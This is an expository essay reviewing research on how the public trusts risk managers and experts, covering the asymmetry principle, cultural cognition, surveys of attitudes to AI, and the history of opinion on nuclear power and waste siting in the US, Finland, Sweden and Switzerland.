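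People can also rely on strangers without knowing their values or history. A buyer in an online auction does not have to care whether the seller is honest if a third party holds the money until the goods arrive. Independent testers with the power to block a release could do something similar for AI. The public would then need a reason to be confident in the testers, who could at least build a record by testing less dangerous models.

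### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that conflicts over risk come from distrust rather than from the public's supposed ignorance and irrationality. He thought that participatory democracy, together with technological and social change, systematically destroys trust. He also argued that trust grows slowly but "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake", which researchers call the asymmetry principle. A lie or an accident is a definite event, whereas good performance is hard to count. For example, Slovic asked how many positive events one day of safe operation at a nuclear plant represents.

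To test the principle, he and his colleagues gave people 45 statements about a nuclear plant, some good news and some bad, and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Eiser and White (2006) reanalysed the answers in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. On a scale from −7 to 7, bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07.

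That result depends on which news the researchers chose. One of the bad statements was that managers had falsified records, and one of the good ones was that they kept good records. Falsifying records is a scandal, while keeping good ones is a minimum expectation, so these two statements would produce an asymmetry even if people weighed good and bad news equally.

The asymmetry also depends on the kind of news. *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) separated statements about single events from statements about standing policies. In Slovic's data, bad events moved trust by 5.10 points and good events by 2.50, while bad policies moved it by 4.35 and good policies by 3.64. In a new study designed to test this distinction, bad and good policies had almost the same effect (1.68 and 1.69 on a scale from −3 to 3). A company that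 wants people to trust it would therefore do better to announce a binding policy than to publicise a single success.

Slovic also tested his principle on nuclear power, an industry that many people already disliked. Bad news about nuclear power could have such a large effect on trust because it is negative or because it is what critics expect to hear. To separate these explanations, White and Eiser used the same kinds of events for the nuclear industry and the pharmaceutical industry, which their participants viewed more favourably. Bad news had the larger effect for the nuclear industry, while good news did for the pharmaceutical industry. White and three other colleagues found a similar contrast between food colourings and vitamins.

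*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) found that people's existing trust affects how they respond to news. People who distrusted the nuclear industry rated both good and bad news about it as less positive than trusting people did, and found the bad news more informative than the good. After either kind of news, they also had less trust than the others. *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* surveyed 393 student nurses about hazards at work and found that bad news reduced trust among those who already had little of it.

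Experts can make mistakes without losing the public's trust. Eiser and White compare risk managers to people in a laboratory who must say whether a faint light is on. A manager can correctly report a danger, miss one, raise a false alarm or correctly give the all-clear, and can be open or secretive about it afterwards. In an experiment about a nuclear plant, openness had a large effect on trust overall, while being right had no significant effect. Trust rose when managers shut the plant and warned residents because of what turned out to be a faulty sensor, and it rose more than when managers openly reported a real danger. It fell most when managers missed a danger and hid the fact.

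If this holds for AI, a company might gain trust by delaying a model over a danger that turned out not to exist. But Eiser and White doubt that people would forgive a series of false alarms, and their participants judged only one event at a time. The participants were also predicting how they would react to imaginary news, and they might react differently if their electricity actually went off.

### Whether trust comes before acceptance

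Trust might be a result of accepting a technology rather than a cause of it, if people who like the technology give its managers the benefit of the doubt. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, were among the researchers who took this possibility seriously. It matters for policy because a government could make a technology more acceptable by appointing trustworthy regulators only if trust comes first. Otherwise, opponents of the technology will come to distrust the new regulators as well.

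Controlling for trust statistically does not establish whether it shapes people's judgements of risk and benefit. Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that people who saw more risk in a hazard saw less benefit, and that this correlation shrank once trust was held fixed. This could happen because trust shapes both judgements, or because a general liking for the technology shapes both judgements and trust, while trust itself has no effect. In the second case, suppose liking correlates 0.7 with trust, 0.7 with perceived benefit and −0.7 with perceived risk, and fully explains the correlations among them. Risk and benefit then have a correlation of −0.7 × 0.7 = −0.49. Holding trust fixed changes this to (−0.49 + 0.49²) ÷ (1 − 0.49²), or about −0.33, because trust is a rough measure of liking.

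Poortinga and Pidgeon looked for better evidence in a survey of 396 Britons about genetically modified food. They asked how good and bad events would affect people's trust, then compared the answers of people with different attitudes to the food. If events shape trust and trust shapes attitudes, supporters and opponents should react to the same event in much the same way. If attitudes shape trust instead, each side should give more weight to news that supports its view.

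Overall, bad news had more effect than good, as in Slovic's study. But people with clear views for or against the food interpreted events to fit those views, which suggests their attitudes shaped their trust. People in the middle, who had no strong attitude to defend, still gave more weight to bad news. So the asymmetry principle may be true of the undecided but mostly an illusion among everyone else. If AI follows the same pattern, an accident would reduce trust most among people who had not made up their minds, and would only confirm what committed opponents already thought.

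Surveys taken before and after a real accident don't rely on people's reactions to imaginary news. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people living about 16 kilometres from a British nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and surveyed them again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power grew only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes strongly predicted their later ones. Pauer and colleagues cite another study in which trust measured five months before the 2011 Fukushima accident predicted how people responded to it. The timing shows that trust wasn't merely a result of those responses, but it doesn't show that trust caused them, because people who had liked nuclear power all along would probably have been more trusting before the accident and calmer after it.

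Siegrist (2021), one of the field's founders, concedes in his review *Trust and Risk Perception* that most studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about causes. He calls for experiments to test whether trust changes attitudes to a technology or results from them, and concludes that trust's importance varies with the hazard and the people surveyed. Twyman and colleagues' experiment partly meets this need by showing that shared values and accuracy make people rely more on an adviser. But its participants were students estimating death rates, and they were not asked to accept a technology they had opposed. The direction of causation therefore remains unclear, including in any survey that uses trust in AI companies to predict support for regulating them.

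### Relying on regulators while doubting them

Another problem with the idea that trust replaces knowledge is that people often know as little about the regulator as about the hazard. Walls and colleagues held 30 focus groups on British safety regulators and compared participants' views of two, the Health and Safety Executive and the Railways Inspectorate. The two bodies were institutionally related, but participants saw them as quite separate and trusted them in very different ways. Few participants had much experience of either. They based their views on what they supposed each body was for, the constraints on it and the kind of risk it dealt with.

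To some extent, these participants judged the regulator by what they thought of the trains, which is the reverse of what Siegrist and Cvetkovich proposed. They had no settled trust in the regulator to use in place of knowledge about trains. The same could easily happen with AI, where someone asked about "the authorities" may not know which authorities those are.

Walls and colleagues developed the idea of critical trust to describe such mixed views. Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls (2007), in *Reliance and scepticism in risk managing institutions*, extended it towards a general model. The complacent Marta and the more sceptical Colin might both circle 5 on the single seven-point trust question that Pauer and colleagues used, and give the same rating for risk. A correlation between trust and perceived risk therefore can't distinguish complacent deference from critical trust, however many people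 take part.

The events that increase people's trust are more informative. In the survey on modified food, Poortinga and Pidgeon found that people attached particular importance to labelling the products, consulting the public, making companies liable for damage and having a test that could detect modified ingredients. All of these except consultation would let people catch or punish a company that misled them. Similarly, the good news in Slovic's list that most raised trust in the nuclear plant's managers was that a local board had the authority to close the plant, while the managers' donations to local charities raised trust least.

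## Experiments on which experts people believe

In an experiment by Twyman and colleagues, London students estimating death rates leaned towards advisers who shared their values. The experimenters supplied the advisers, so the students never had to decide who was an expert. Outside the experiment, people have to decide this for themselves, and Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that their values guide this choice too. If he is right, two people who are both willing to follow the experts on AI could still end up on opposite sides because they follow different people.

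### Two scales for values

Kahan's theory grew out of *Risk and Culture*, a 1982 book by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They thought that people worry about the dangers that suit their way of living together. For example, the belief that factories are poisoning the river is useful to a commune that dislikes big business, while a factory owner who dislikes inspectors benefits from believing that rivers recover. Kahan states the premise more formally in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, where he writes that people's beliefs about dangers to society reflect and reinforce their commitment to some ideal social order.

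Douglas and Wildavsky sorted these ways of life on two axes. "Grid" is how much rank and role limit what a person may do, and "group" is how much people see themselves as part of a collective. *Navigating the Cultural Maze* (Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues, 2024) describes the four types that result from crossing the axes. Hierarchists are high on both and individualists are low on both. Egalitarians belong to strong groups with few ranks, while fatalists feel constrained by rules and have little sense of belonging to a group.

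Early survey researchers gave each type its own set of questions and found that many people scored highly on several types at once. Kahan instead measured a person's **worldview** as their position on two scales, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. A typical question for the hierarchy scale is whether society would be better off if wealth were shared more equally, and one for the individualism scale is whether the government interferes too much in everyday life. The American disputes that interest Kahan are mostly between hierarchical individualists, who respect rank and dislike regulation, and egalitarian communitarians, who want more equality and more collective provision.

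**Cultural cognition** is the tendency to believe or dismiss experts and evidence of risk depending on the values of one's group. Kahan attributes it to the risk of losing standing in the group. One voter's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but she could lose her friends' respect if she disagrees with them about it. She therefore has a reason to believe what they believe, though she may not be aware of it.

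### The same scientist with two opinions

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) investigated why the public persistently disagrees about facts on which scientists largely agree. They asked 1,500 American adults what most expert scientists believed about whether humans are warming the planet, whether nuclear waste can be stored safely deep underground, and whether allowing people to carry concealed handguns reduces violent crime.

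People with opposing worldviews gave opposing answers, and each side tended to think that scientists agreed with them. The researchers compared these answers with reports from the US National Academy of Sciences, which had accepted the human role in global warming, supported deep burial of nuclear waste and found the evidence on handguns inconclusive. Neither side agreed with the Academy on all three issues, so the split was not simply between a group that followed science and one that ignored it.

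These answers show only correlations, so the researchers added an experiment. They asked people to imagine a friend who was undecided about one of the subjects and was thinking of reading a book on it. The friend wanted to know whether the author seemed a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The researchers invented an author for each subject, with a doctorate from one elite university, a professorship at another and membership of the National Academy. They varied only what he had written, randomly assigning some people an excerpt in which he called the risk serious and well established, and others one in which he called it slight or unproven.

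In the study's statistical model, hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to call the climate scientist an expert when he warned of danger. When the same scientist, with the same career, called the evidence unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were over 50 points less likely than hierarchical individualists to call him an expert. The gaps were roughly 60 points for handguns and between 20 and 30 for nuclear waste.

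People were randomly assigned an excerpt to read, so the author's opinion must have changed how they rated him. Neither group was hostile to experts, and each readily accepted a distinguished professor who agreed with it. A pollster who asked these people whether they trusted scientists might have found no difference between the groups.

This kind of selection can also distort people's idea of what most experts think. Suppose that 90 of 100 scientists believe a technology is dangerous and 10 believe it is safe. A woman who thinks it is dangerous regards as real experts nine in ten of the scientists who agree with her, but only two in ten of those who don't. She therefore counts 81 experts who believe it is dangerous and 2 who believe it is safe, and concludes that experts almost all agree. A man who thinks it is safe applies the same rule, counts 18 who believe it is dangerous and 9 who believe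 it is safe, and concludes that experts are divided. Both believe they are deferring to the weight of expert opinion. Goldman advised novices to consider how many experts agree, but that advice is much less useful if the novice's own view decides who gets counted.

The question, though, combined "trustworthy" and "knowledgeable", so someone who thought the author was brilliant but biased could not easily say so. Some people may also have used their answers to express disagreement with him. Recommending a book to an imaginary friend had no real consequences, and a patient choosing between two real surgeons would presumably pay more attention to where they trained.

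### Bias or reasonable doubt

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised a more basic objection in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019). They argued that people who want only to be accurate can produce the same pattern if they start with different beliefs about the subject and about which sources are credible. Anyone who is fairly sure of something has grounds to doubt a stranger who denies it. If a man with a physics degree says that the Moon is hollow, most people will reasonably think less of his physics.

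Suppose Dipa thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and Marta thinks there is a 10 percent chance. A professor neither has heard of says that it is dangerous. Both start out 80 percent sure that someone with his credentials is a real expert. Both also assume that real experts are right 90 percent of the time and that people who aren't real experts are right half the time.

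Dipa thinks a real expert had an 82 percent chance of saying "dangerous" (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 50 percent for anyone else. Hearing him say it raises her confidence that he is an expert from 80 percent to 87 percent (0.8 × 0.82 ÷ (0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.5)). Marta thinks a real expert had only an 18 percent chance of saying it, so her confidence falls from 80 percent to 59 percent. If each woman calls somebody an expert only when she is at least 70 percent sure, Dipa will call him one and Marta won't. A survey of a thousand Dipas and a thousand Martas would then find a gap of 100 points, even though none of them was protecting anything. The size of the gaps in the 2011 experiment therefore doesn't prove bias.

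The professor's statement did, however, raise Marta's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10 percent to 34 percent. If she had dismissed him because her friends think AI worries are silly, her estimate would have stayed at 10 percent. To tell reasonable doubt from bias, researchers need to measure whether people's beliefs about the danger change when an expert speaks, which ratings of the expert's credibility don't show.

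Kahan had already considered a similar objection. His *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016) defines motivated reasoning as an unconscious tendency to fit one's assessment of facts to some goal other than finding the truth. It explains this with Bayes's rule: prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds. The prior odds are how likely a claim seemed before the new evidence, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Marta's prior odds were 1 to 9 and her likelihood ratio was 0.82 ÷ 0.18, or about 4.6, which gives posterior odds of about 1 to 2.

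Kahan focuses on how people arrive at the likelihood ratio, the weight they give new evidence. In ordinary confirmation bias, they give evidence more weight because it fits what they already believe, while in politically motivated reasoning they do so because it fits what their group believes. Kahan (2016) acknowledges that the two are easy to confuse, because a person's identity will usually have shaped her earlier beliefs too. Her beliefs and her treatment of new evidence will then match even though neither causes the other. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, someone who lets her existing beliefs affect how she weighs evidence, but also applies sound tests to it, will still get closer to the truth, though more slowly, whereas someone who weighs evidence purely by its fit with her group can't expect to get closer at all.

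This account clearly explains what the bias would be, but it doesn't show that the people in the 2011 experiment had it. Dipa and Marta used the same likelihood ratio of 4.6, as Kahan's standard requires, and still disagreed about whether the professor was an expert.

Evidence from careful reasoners also supports Kahan. The Cultural Cognition Project (2016) reports that, in multiple studies, people who scored highest on measures of conscious, effortful thinking were the most polarised about climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people disagree because they rely on lazy shortcuts, since careful thinkers should then agree more. It is weaker evidence against Druckman and McGrath, because a careful thinker who wants to be accurate will be quicker to notice that a source contradicts what she knows, and may have more arguments for her own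 side.

*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. Some participants read about geoengineering, the use of large-scale technology to counteract warming, before they judged a piece of climate research. They were less divided by worldview over whether the research was sound than participants who had not read about it. The existence of a possible remedy is no evidence about whether a study of the problem is sound, so reading about geoengineering gave people who cared only about accuracy no reason to judge the research differently. But hierarchical individualists who disliked climate science because it seemed to lead to regulation could become more willing to accept the research once they read that it might lead to engineering projects instead.

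The most direct test would be to change the values of randomly chosen people and see whether their fears change too. Lord (2018), in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, tried this with 594 people. Half of them got material meant to make them more egalitarian, together with a reminder of death, which some psychologists think makes people cling to their values. Afterwards, the two halves had the same worldviews and the same perceptions of risk. Because the material didn't change people's values, the experiment couldn't show whether changing them would also change their fears.

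Cultural cognition probably happens, but the famous gaps of 50 and 70 points are a poor measure of its size. An unknown part of them is what we would expect from sensible people who had honestly reached different conclusions beforehand. Both explanations have much the same implication for choosing who should deliver a warning about AI. Elite credentials won't make a speaker much more credible to an audience that already thinks the message absurd, and it would help to have speakers whom different audiences already find credible.

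### Trouble with the scales

Kahan's worldview scales were made for Americans, and Lord reports that scales developed in the United States are less reliable elsewhere and predict people's views of risk less well. He wrote new questions for Britain, tested them on a nationally representative sample of 1,533 people, and kept nine that measure hierarchy and six that measure individualism. The new scales predicted British perceptions of risk broadly in line with the theory, which suggests that much of the problem abroad is the wording of the questions. For example, a question about government interference presumably means something different to people who grew up with the National Health Service.

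Rewording the survey questions may not be enough to make them work in every country. Borozdina and colleagues compared 558 people in Arkansas with 1,374 in Seoul, using questions that Hank Jenkins-Smith, Kahan's co-author in 2011, had developed for the four original types. These questions differ from Kahan's scales but rest on the same theory. In Seoul, people who agreed with one statement about hierarchy did not reliably agree with the others, so the statements may not have been measuring a single outlook there. The answers also predicted environmental concern and political ideology less well in Seoul than in Arkansas.

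One concern is that, in the United States, the scales may just be an indirect measure of which party people vote for. Borozdina and colleagues note that American egalitarians lean towards the Democrats and individualists towards the Republicans, although hierarchists have backed both liberal and conservative policies. Kahan doesn't really dispute this in his later work. The Cultural Cognition Project calls reasoning politically motivated when its goal is to agree with people who share one's *political* outlook. If party and worldview are both rough signs of the group someone belongs to, they should overlap. Lord's results suggest that worldviews add something beyond left-right ideology, because his British scales were still related to perceptions of risk when he controlled for it.

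Still, the two readings lead to different predictions about a new technology. If people judge it mainly by their values, egalitarians should worry about AI as soon as they see that it could concentrate power in a few companies, whatever politicians say. If people mostly follow their party, nobody can tell which party's supporters will fear AI until politicians have taken positions on it.

### Worldviews and AI before chatbots

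For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, before most politicians had taken a position on AI and a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. In April and May, they also surveyed 425 students who were finishing a graduate course on AI at Georgia Tech. They call the students experts, but that label is too strong because, although most worked in computing, only about 12 percent worked directly in AI.

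All participants said whether they expected AI to benefit them personally and to benefit society. They also said whether AI should be used, whether it should be "carefully managed", and whether the government should regulate it. The researchers measured four values: individualism, egalitarianism, general dislike of risk, and techno-scepticism, meaning discomfort with new technology and suspicion of the people who develop it.

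The researchers analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions at once. In such a model, researchers draw arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects, and a computer finds the arrow strengths that best reproduce the correlations in the data. This model had arrows from the four values and from personal characteristics, including age, income and political orientation, to all five attitudes. It also had arrows from the two kinds of expected benefit to the three kinds of support. To see how much the values mattered, the researchers set the strength of every arrow from a value to an attitude to zero and fitted the model again. The table shows the percentage of variance that each version explained.

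| Attitude | Full model | Without the four values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27.4 | 13.4 |
| AI will benefit society | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| AI should be used | 47.0 | 46.1 |
| AI should be carefully managed | 23.5 | 9.0 |
| The government should regulate AI | 20.1 | 8.4 |

Adding the values more than doubled how much the model explained about governance, even though it already included political orientation. The values seem to add almost nothing on use, but that is partly because the model could still predict use from expected benefit. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also advise caution with the figures for use, because the model fit those answers less well.

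This result is weaker evidence for cultural cognition than it looks, because two of the four values, dislike of risk and techno-scepticism, aren't part of Kahan's account of worldviews. The techno-scepticism scale is also close to a measure of views on AI itself. It included the statement "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and people who agreed with that probably already had a view about managing AI. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain with only individualism and egalitarianism in the model.

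Egalitarians have been less supportive than average of many other technologies, but they expected more personal benefit from AI and generally supported its use more. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have hoped automated systems would weaken unfair hierarchies, for instance by replacing a prejudiced manager with a neutral program. The researchers point out that AI developers were by then increasingly worried about biased software, so the public may not have heard about the problem.

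Some of the reversal could come from respondents' habit of agreeing with survey statements. Kahan's short scale had proved unreliable in two small pilots, so the researchers kept only statements on which agreement meant a higher score. People who agree with almost any statement would have scored high on both egalitarianism and individualism, and perhaps also agreed that AI should be used. Both values did predict support for AI, and oddly, so did a dislike of risk. But habitual agreement can't explain all of the reversal, because the techno-scepticism statements were worded the same way and predicted less support, and the main results changed little when the researchers removed inattentive respondents.

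Egalitarians in the public sample supported AI-controlled weapons more than others did, but egalitarian students supported them less than other students. The researchers suspect that campaigns against such weapons had reached people in computing but not the wider public. If so, egalitarians turned against the weapons only after someone had connected the issue to their values. The comparison was exploratory and the two samples differed in many other ways, but the result fits the idea that people need cues to judge what to fear based on their values.

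Expecting to benefit from AI was much more closely related to wanting it used than to wanting it governed. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues removed the paths from expected benefit to support in their model, the variance explained fell only from 23.5 to 22.0 percent for careful management and from 20.1 to 19.0 percent for government regulation. People in cities and people with higher incomes expected more benefit for themselves and were keener on both using AI and regulating it. Older and more conservative people expected less benefit and were less keen on both. Enthusiasm for AI is therefore a poor guide to whether someone wants outside checks on it. Persuading people of AI's benefits might win customers without making anyone less inclined to regulate it.

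All of this comes from one survey conducted at one time, and the model's causal arrows are assumptions. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that a model with different arrows could fit the data equally well. For example, people might expect benefits from AI because they already support it.

The survey also didn't ask people which AI experts they believed, so it tests whether worldviews divide people over AI but not whether they divide people over who counts as an AI expert. More recent evidence doesn't suggest a deep split, since views of AI scientists are only weakly politicised and some 2025 data show no effect of ideology on attitudes to AI. That could change quickly, because AI executives and the president are now publicly disputing a slowdown, the kind of cue people didn't have in 2021. The 2011 experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could give an invented computer scientist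 the same distinguished career in every version, vary whether he calls advanced AI dangerous or safe, and ask participants whether they consider him an expert. They should also ask participants how dangerous they think AI is before and after reading his views, to distinguish people who doubt his expertise from people who ignore what he says.

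## The history of public trust in nuclear power

Americans have had since the 1950s to judge the scientists, companies and officials in charge of nuclear power, whereas people in an experiment on expertise judge an invented professor in a few minutes. Pollsters have surveyed Americans about nuclear power regularly since the early 1970s. Most of these surveys asked whether people favoured it, not whom they trusted, so a change in support does not necessarily mean a change in trust.

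### Support before Three Mile Island

At one point in the 1970s, supporters of nuclear power outnumbered opponents by three to one in the Harris poll, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of American polls. Some of this support probably came from deference to experts. *Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981) drew on 228 surveys, including one from October 1979 about who should settle a dispute over where to build a reactor. Forty percent of respondents chose specialised scientists and engineers first, 32 percent a local referendum, 8 percent a federal regulator and 5 percent the power company. The survey took place six months after the Three Mile Island accident, so a good deal of deference to scientists evidently survived it.

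Many people in early polls had not formed a view. In 1975, 18 percent could not say whether nuclear plants were safe. By October 1978 that share had fallen to 8 percent, while the share calling the plants "not so safe" or dangerous had risen from 18 to 28 percent and the share calling them safe had hardly changed.

Some supporters of nuclear power also wanted its experts to be challenged. In the same 1978 survey, 52 percent thought the public was better off because protest groups had delayed the building of nuclear plants. Supporters of building more plants outnumbered opponents by two to one that month, so some of them must have welcomed the delays. Those supporters' attitude was closer to critical trust than to complacent deference.

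The decline before Three Mile Island was mostly in people's willingness to live near a reactor. Between 1975 and 1978, the share who would accept a new nuclear plant in their own area fell from 55 to 43 percent. Rankin and colleagues found no trend over the same years in support for building more plants somewhere in the country. Resources reported that opposition was rising in the last months before the accident, but such a short rise could easily fail to show up in a four-year trend.

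### A regulator that also promoted the industry

In the early years of nuclear power, its regulator had a conflict of interest. A 1954 law gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the jobs of making nuclear weapons, encouraging private companies to use nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, the AEC put weapons and promotion first. This gradually damaged its credibility as a regulator and the public's confidence in its safety programme.

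An agency's duty to promote nuclear power makes even its honest reassurances less informative. Suppose people think a reactor is as likely to be unsafe as safe. If an independent inspector approves 95 percent of safe reactors and 10 percent of unsafe ones, her approval should raise their confidence that the reactor is safe from 50 to 90 percent. If an inspector from an agency that wants more reactors approves 95 percent of safe ones and 60 percent of unsafe ones, his approval should raise their confidence only to 61 percent, even if he did this inspection perfectly.

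During the 1960s, more and more critics complained that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, the siting of plants and the environment. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the agency regulating it should not also promote it. President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC that October. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and a new research agency took over the AEC's other work and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

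The NRC benefits from this account because it contrasts the agency with its predecessor. If the conflict of interest had been the main reason people distrusted nuclear power, splitting the agency should have increased trust, but people became less willing to live near a reactor in the years that followed. Few of them may have noticed the reorganisation, or it may have come too late to change their minds.

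### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, with no apparent harm to anyone's health. In polls by the firm Cambridge Reports, support for building more plants fell from 50 percent just before the accident to 39 percent about two months later, then quickly recovered to 46 percent. Support averaged 51 percent in the four years before the accident and 45 percent from then to mid-1981. Opposition rose from 30 percent to 40 percent on average, more than support fell, because fewer people remained undecided. The change was especially large and lasting among women.

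Acceptance of local plants continued its longer slide. It had been 57 percent in 1971 and was 28 percent by 1980.

The Three Mile Island accident had little immediate effect on whether people thought reactors were safe. In April 1979, 67 percent called them very or somewhat safe, compared with 64 percent six months earlier. Rankin and colleagues report that 52 percent rated the power company's handling of the accident negatively and 33 percent positively. Ratings of the NRC were almost evenly split, and those of Pennsylvania's state officials were favourable. Only 20 percent thought public officials had honestly told people all they knew about the danger, while 55 percent thought the danger was greater than officials had admitted. Among opponents of nuclear power, 69 percent thought officials had understated the danger, compared with 44 percent of supporters, so some of the distrust probably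 came from views people already held.

Few Americans wanted to abandon nuclear power, but many wanted oversight. Resources reports that 15 to 20 percent wanted to close every plant permanently and build no more, while 67 to 75 percent approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions had been answered. Only 21 to 26 percent disapproved of licensing more plants under stricter safety standards.

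The effect on American opinion of the much worse accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, is harder to establish. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, whose analysis of 26 years of polls appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, found that opposition to new plants was already growing strongly in the early 1980s. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a firm that specialises in polls on nuclear energy, describes only a slight drop in support after Chernobyl, followed by a recovery within months. Both findings count against the common account that the accident turned American ambivalence into lasting majority opposition.

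Some of this disagreement probably comes from the questions, since a person can accept a country's existing reactors and oppose building more. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reports that 45 percent of Americans supported using nuclear power in 1999, ten points fewer than in 1989. Support fell even though there was no major accident in that decade and 60 percent thought the plants had become safer.

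### Yucca Mountain

In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for burying the country's most radioactive waste. Most technical experts thought deep burial was safe. But Congress left the project to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's weapons plants and its work promoting nuclear power. Those plants had leaked waste for decades, and cleaning them up was estimated to cost more than $150 billion.

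Slovic, Flynn and Layman, in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, describe telephone surveys of more than 2,500 people in Nevada, in southern California and nationwide in autumn 1989, when the Department of Energy was planning a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. Nationally, 68 percent disagreed that the department could be trusted to disclose accidents and serious problems promptly and fully. In Nevada, 69 percent said they would vote against the repository and 14 percent said they would vote for it. Nearly three-quarters of Nevadans wanted the state to keep fighting it even if that meant turning down federal benefits. By March 1991, the share of Nevadans who would vote against it had reached 80 percent.

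On the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevadans most trusted their governor, who opposed it, to do the right thing. They least trusted the Department of Energy, Congress and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC had been separate from the promoters of nuclear power for about 15 years by then, so a regulator's formal independence doesn't guarantee public trust.

Flynn, Burns and colleagues (1992), in *Trust as a Determinant of Opposition to a High‐Level Radioactive Waste Repository*, fitted a structural equation model to answers from the 1989 Nevada survey. In the model, people who trusted the repository's managers saw less risk, and those who saw less risk were less opposed. Expected economic benefits were not a significant factor. *Public opposition to the siting of the high-level nuclear waste repository* found a similarly strong link between trust and perceived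 risk in a separate Nevada survey from 1988. Because both surveys questioned people only once, perceived risk could have caused the distrust instead.

The words people associated with the repository also raise some doubt about how much of the opposition to it can be explained by distrust. The researchers began by asking 3,334 people what came to mind when they thought of an underground nuclear waste repository. Of the 10,000 answers, 1,683 were words such as "dangerous" or "toxic", and 37 were "safe". Only 32 fell in the category for hostility to decision makers and the process, although a few others, such as "stupid", may also have expressed distrust. The question was about a place, so it gave people little reason to mention managers. Still, many Nevadans would probably have disliked the repository whoever ran it.

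### Waste siting in Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden have got much further with burying their waste. Finland has built a repository at Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, whose council voted for it by 20 to 7 in 2000. Sweden chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, whose council voted in favour by 38 to 7 in 2020. The table compares how the three countries made their decisions.

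| | United States | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local veto | Nevada could object, but Congress could overrule it, and did in 2002 | The municipality had an absolute veto | The municipality had a veto that the government could override only in exceptional cases |
| Who builds | A government department | A company owned by nuclear utilities | A company owned by nuclear utilities |
| Separate safety regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
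| Stages | Congress cut the list of candidates to one in 1987 | Site studies from the 1980s, approval in principle in 2001, construction licence in 2015 | Studies in eight municipalities from the 1990s, choice of site in 2009, government approval in 2022 |

The comparison shows that a democracy can find a site for nuclear waste with local consent, but not that the veto or the stages produced that consent. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, which bring jobs and familiarity, while Nevada had none and had been the site of nuclear weapons tests. Finns and Swedes also tend to trust their governments more than Americans do. All three countries had a separate regulator, so this alone can't explain the different outcomes.

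A veto also affects which towns remain candidates. In Sweden, voters rejected further studies in referendums in Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997, and the company left. If a developer keeps asking until it finds a willing town, support at the final site will be high even if the right to refuse didn't change anyone's mind.

Sweden's own history is better evidence of the effect of asking for local consent than the contrast with Nevada, because national differences in trust can't explain a change within one country. In the 1980s, the company drilled test holes without first seeking consent and met determined protests. It made much more progress after it began asking for volunteers in the 1990s. But it also ended up in towns that already had reactors, so the effect of asking remains uncertain.

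### The same people before and after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan. Swiss researchers happened to have surveyed people about nuclear power a few months earlier and could question the same people again. Panel studies like this one show how individuals change, whereas most polls question a different sample each time.

For *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Visschers and Siegrist (2013) surveyed 790 people five months before the Fukushima accident and again directly after it. Trust in those running nuclear power and acceptance of it both fell. But people's trust before the accident strongly predicted their trust after it. In both surveys, people with more trust saw more benefit and less risk, and these relationships changed little after the accident.

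Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, followed 463 people through a third survey that October. The participants' average acceptance of nuclear power fell moderately, and their answers at different times were highly correlated. Fukushima made the Swiss more negative overall, but earlier supporters mostly remained more positive than earlier opponents.

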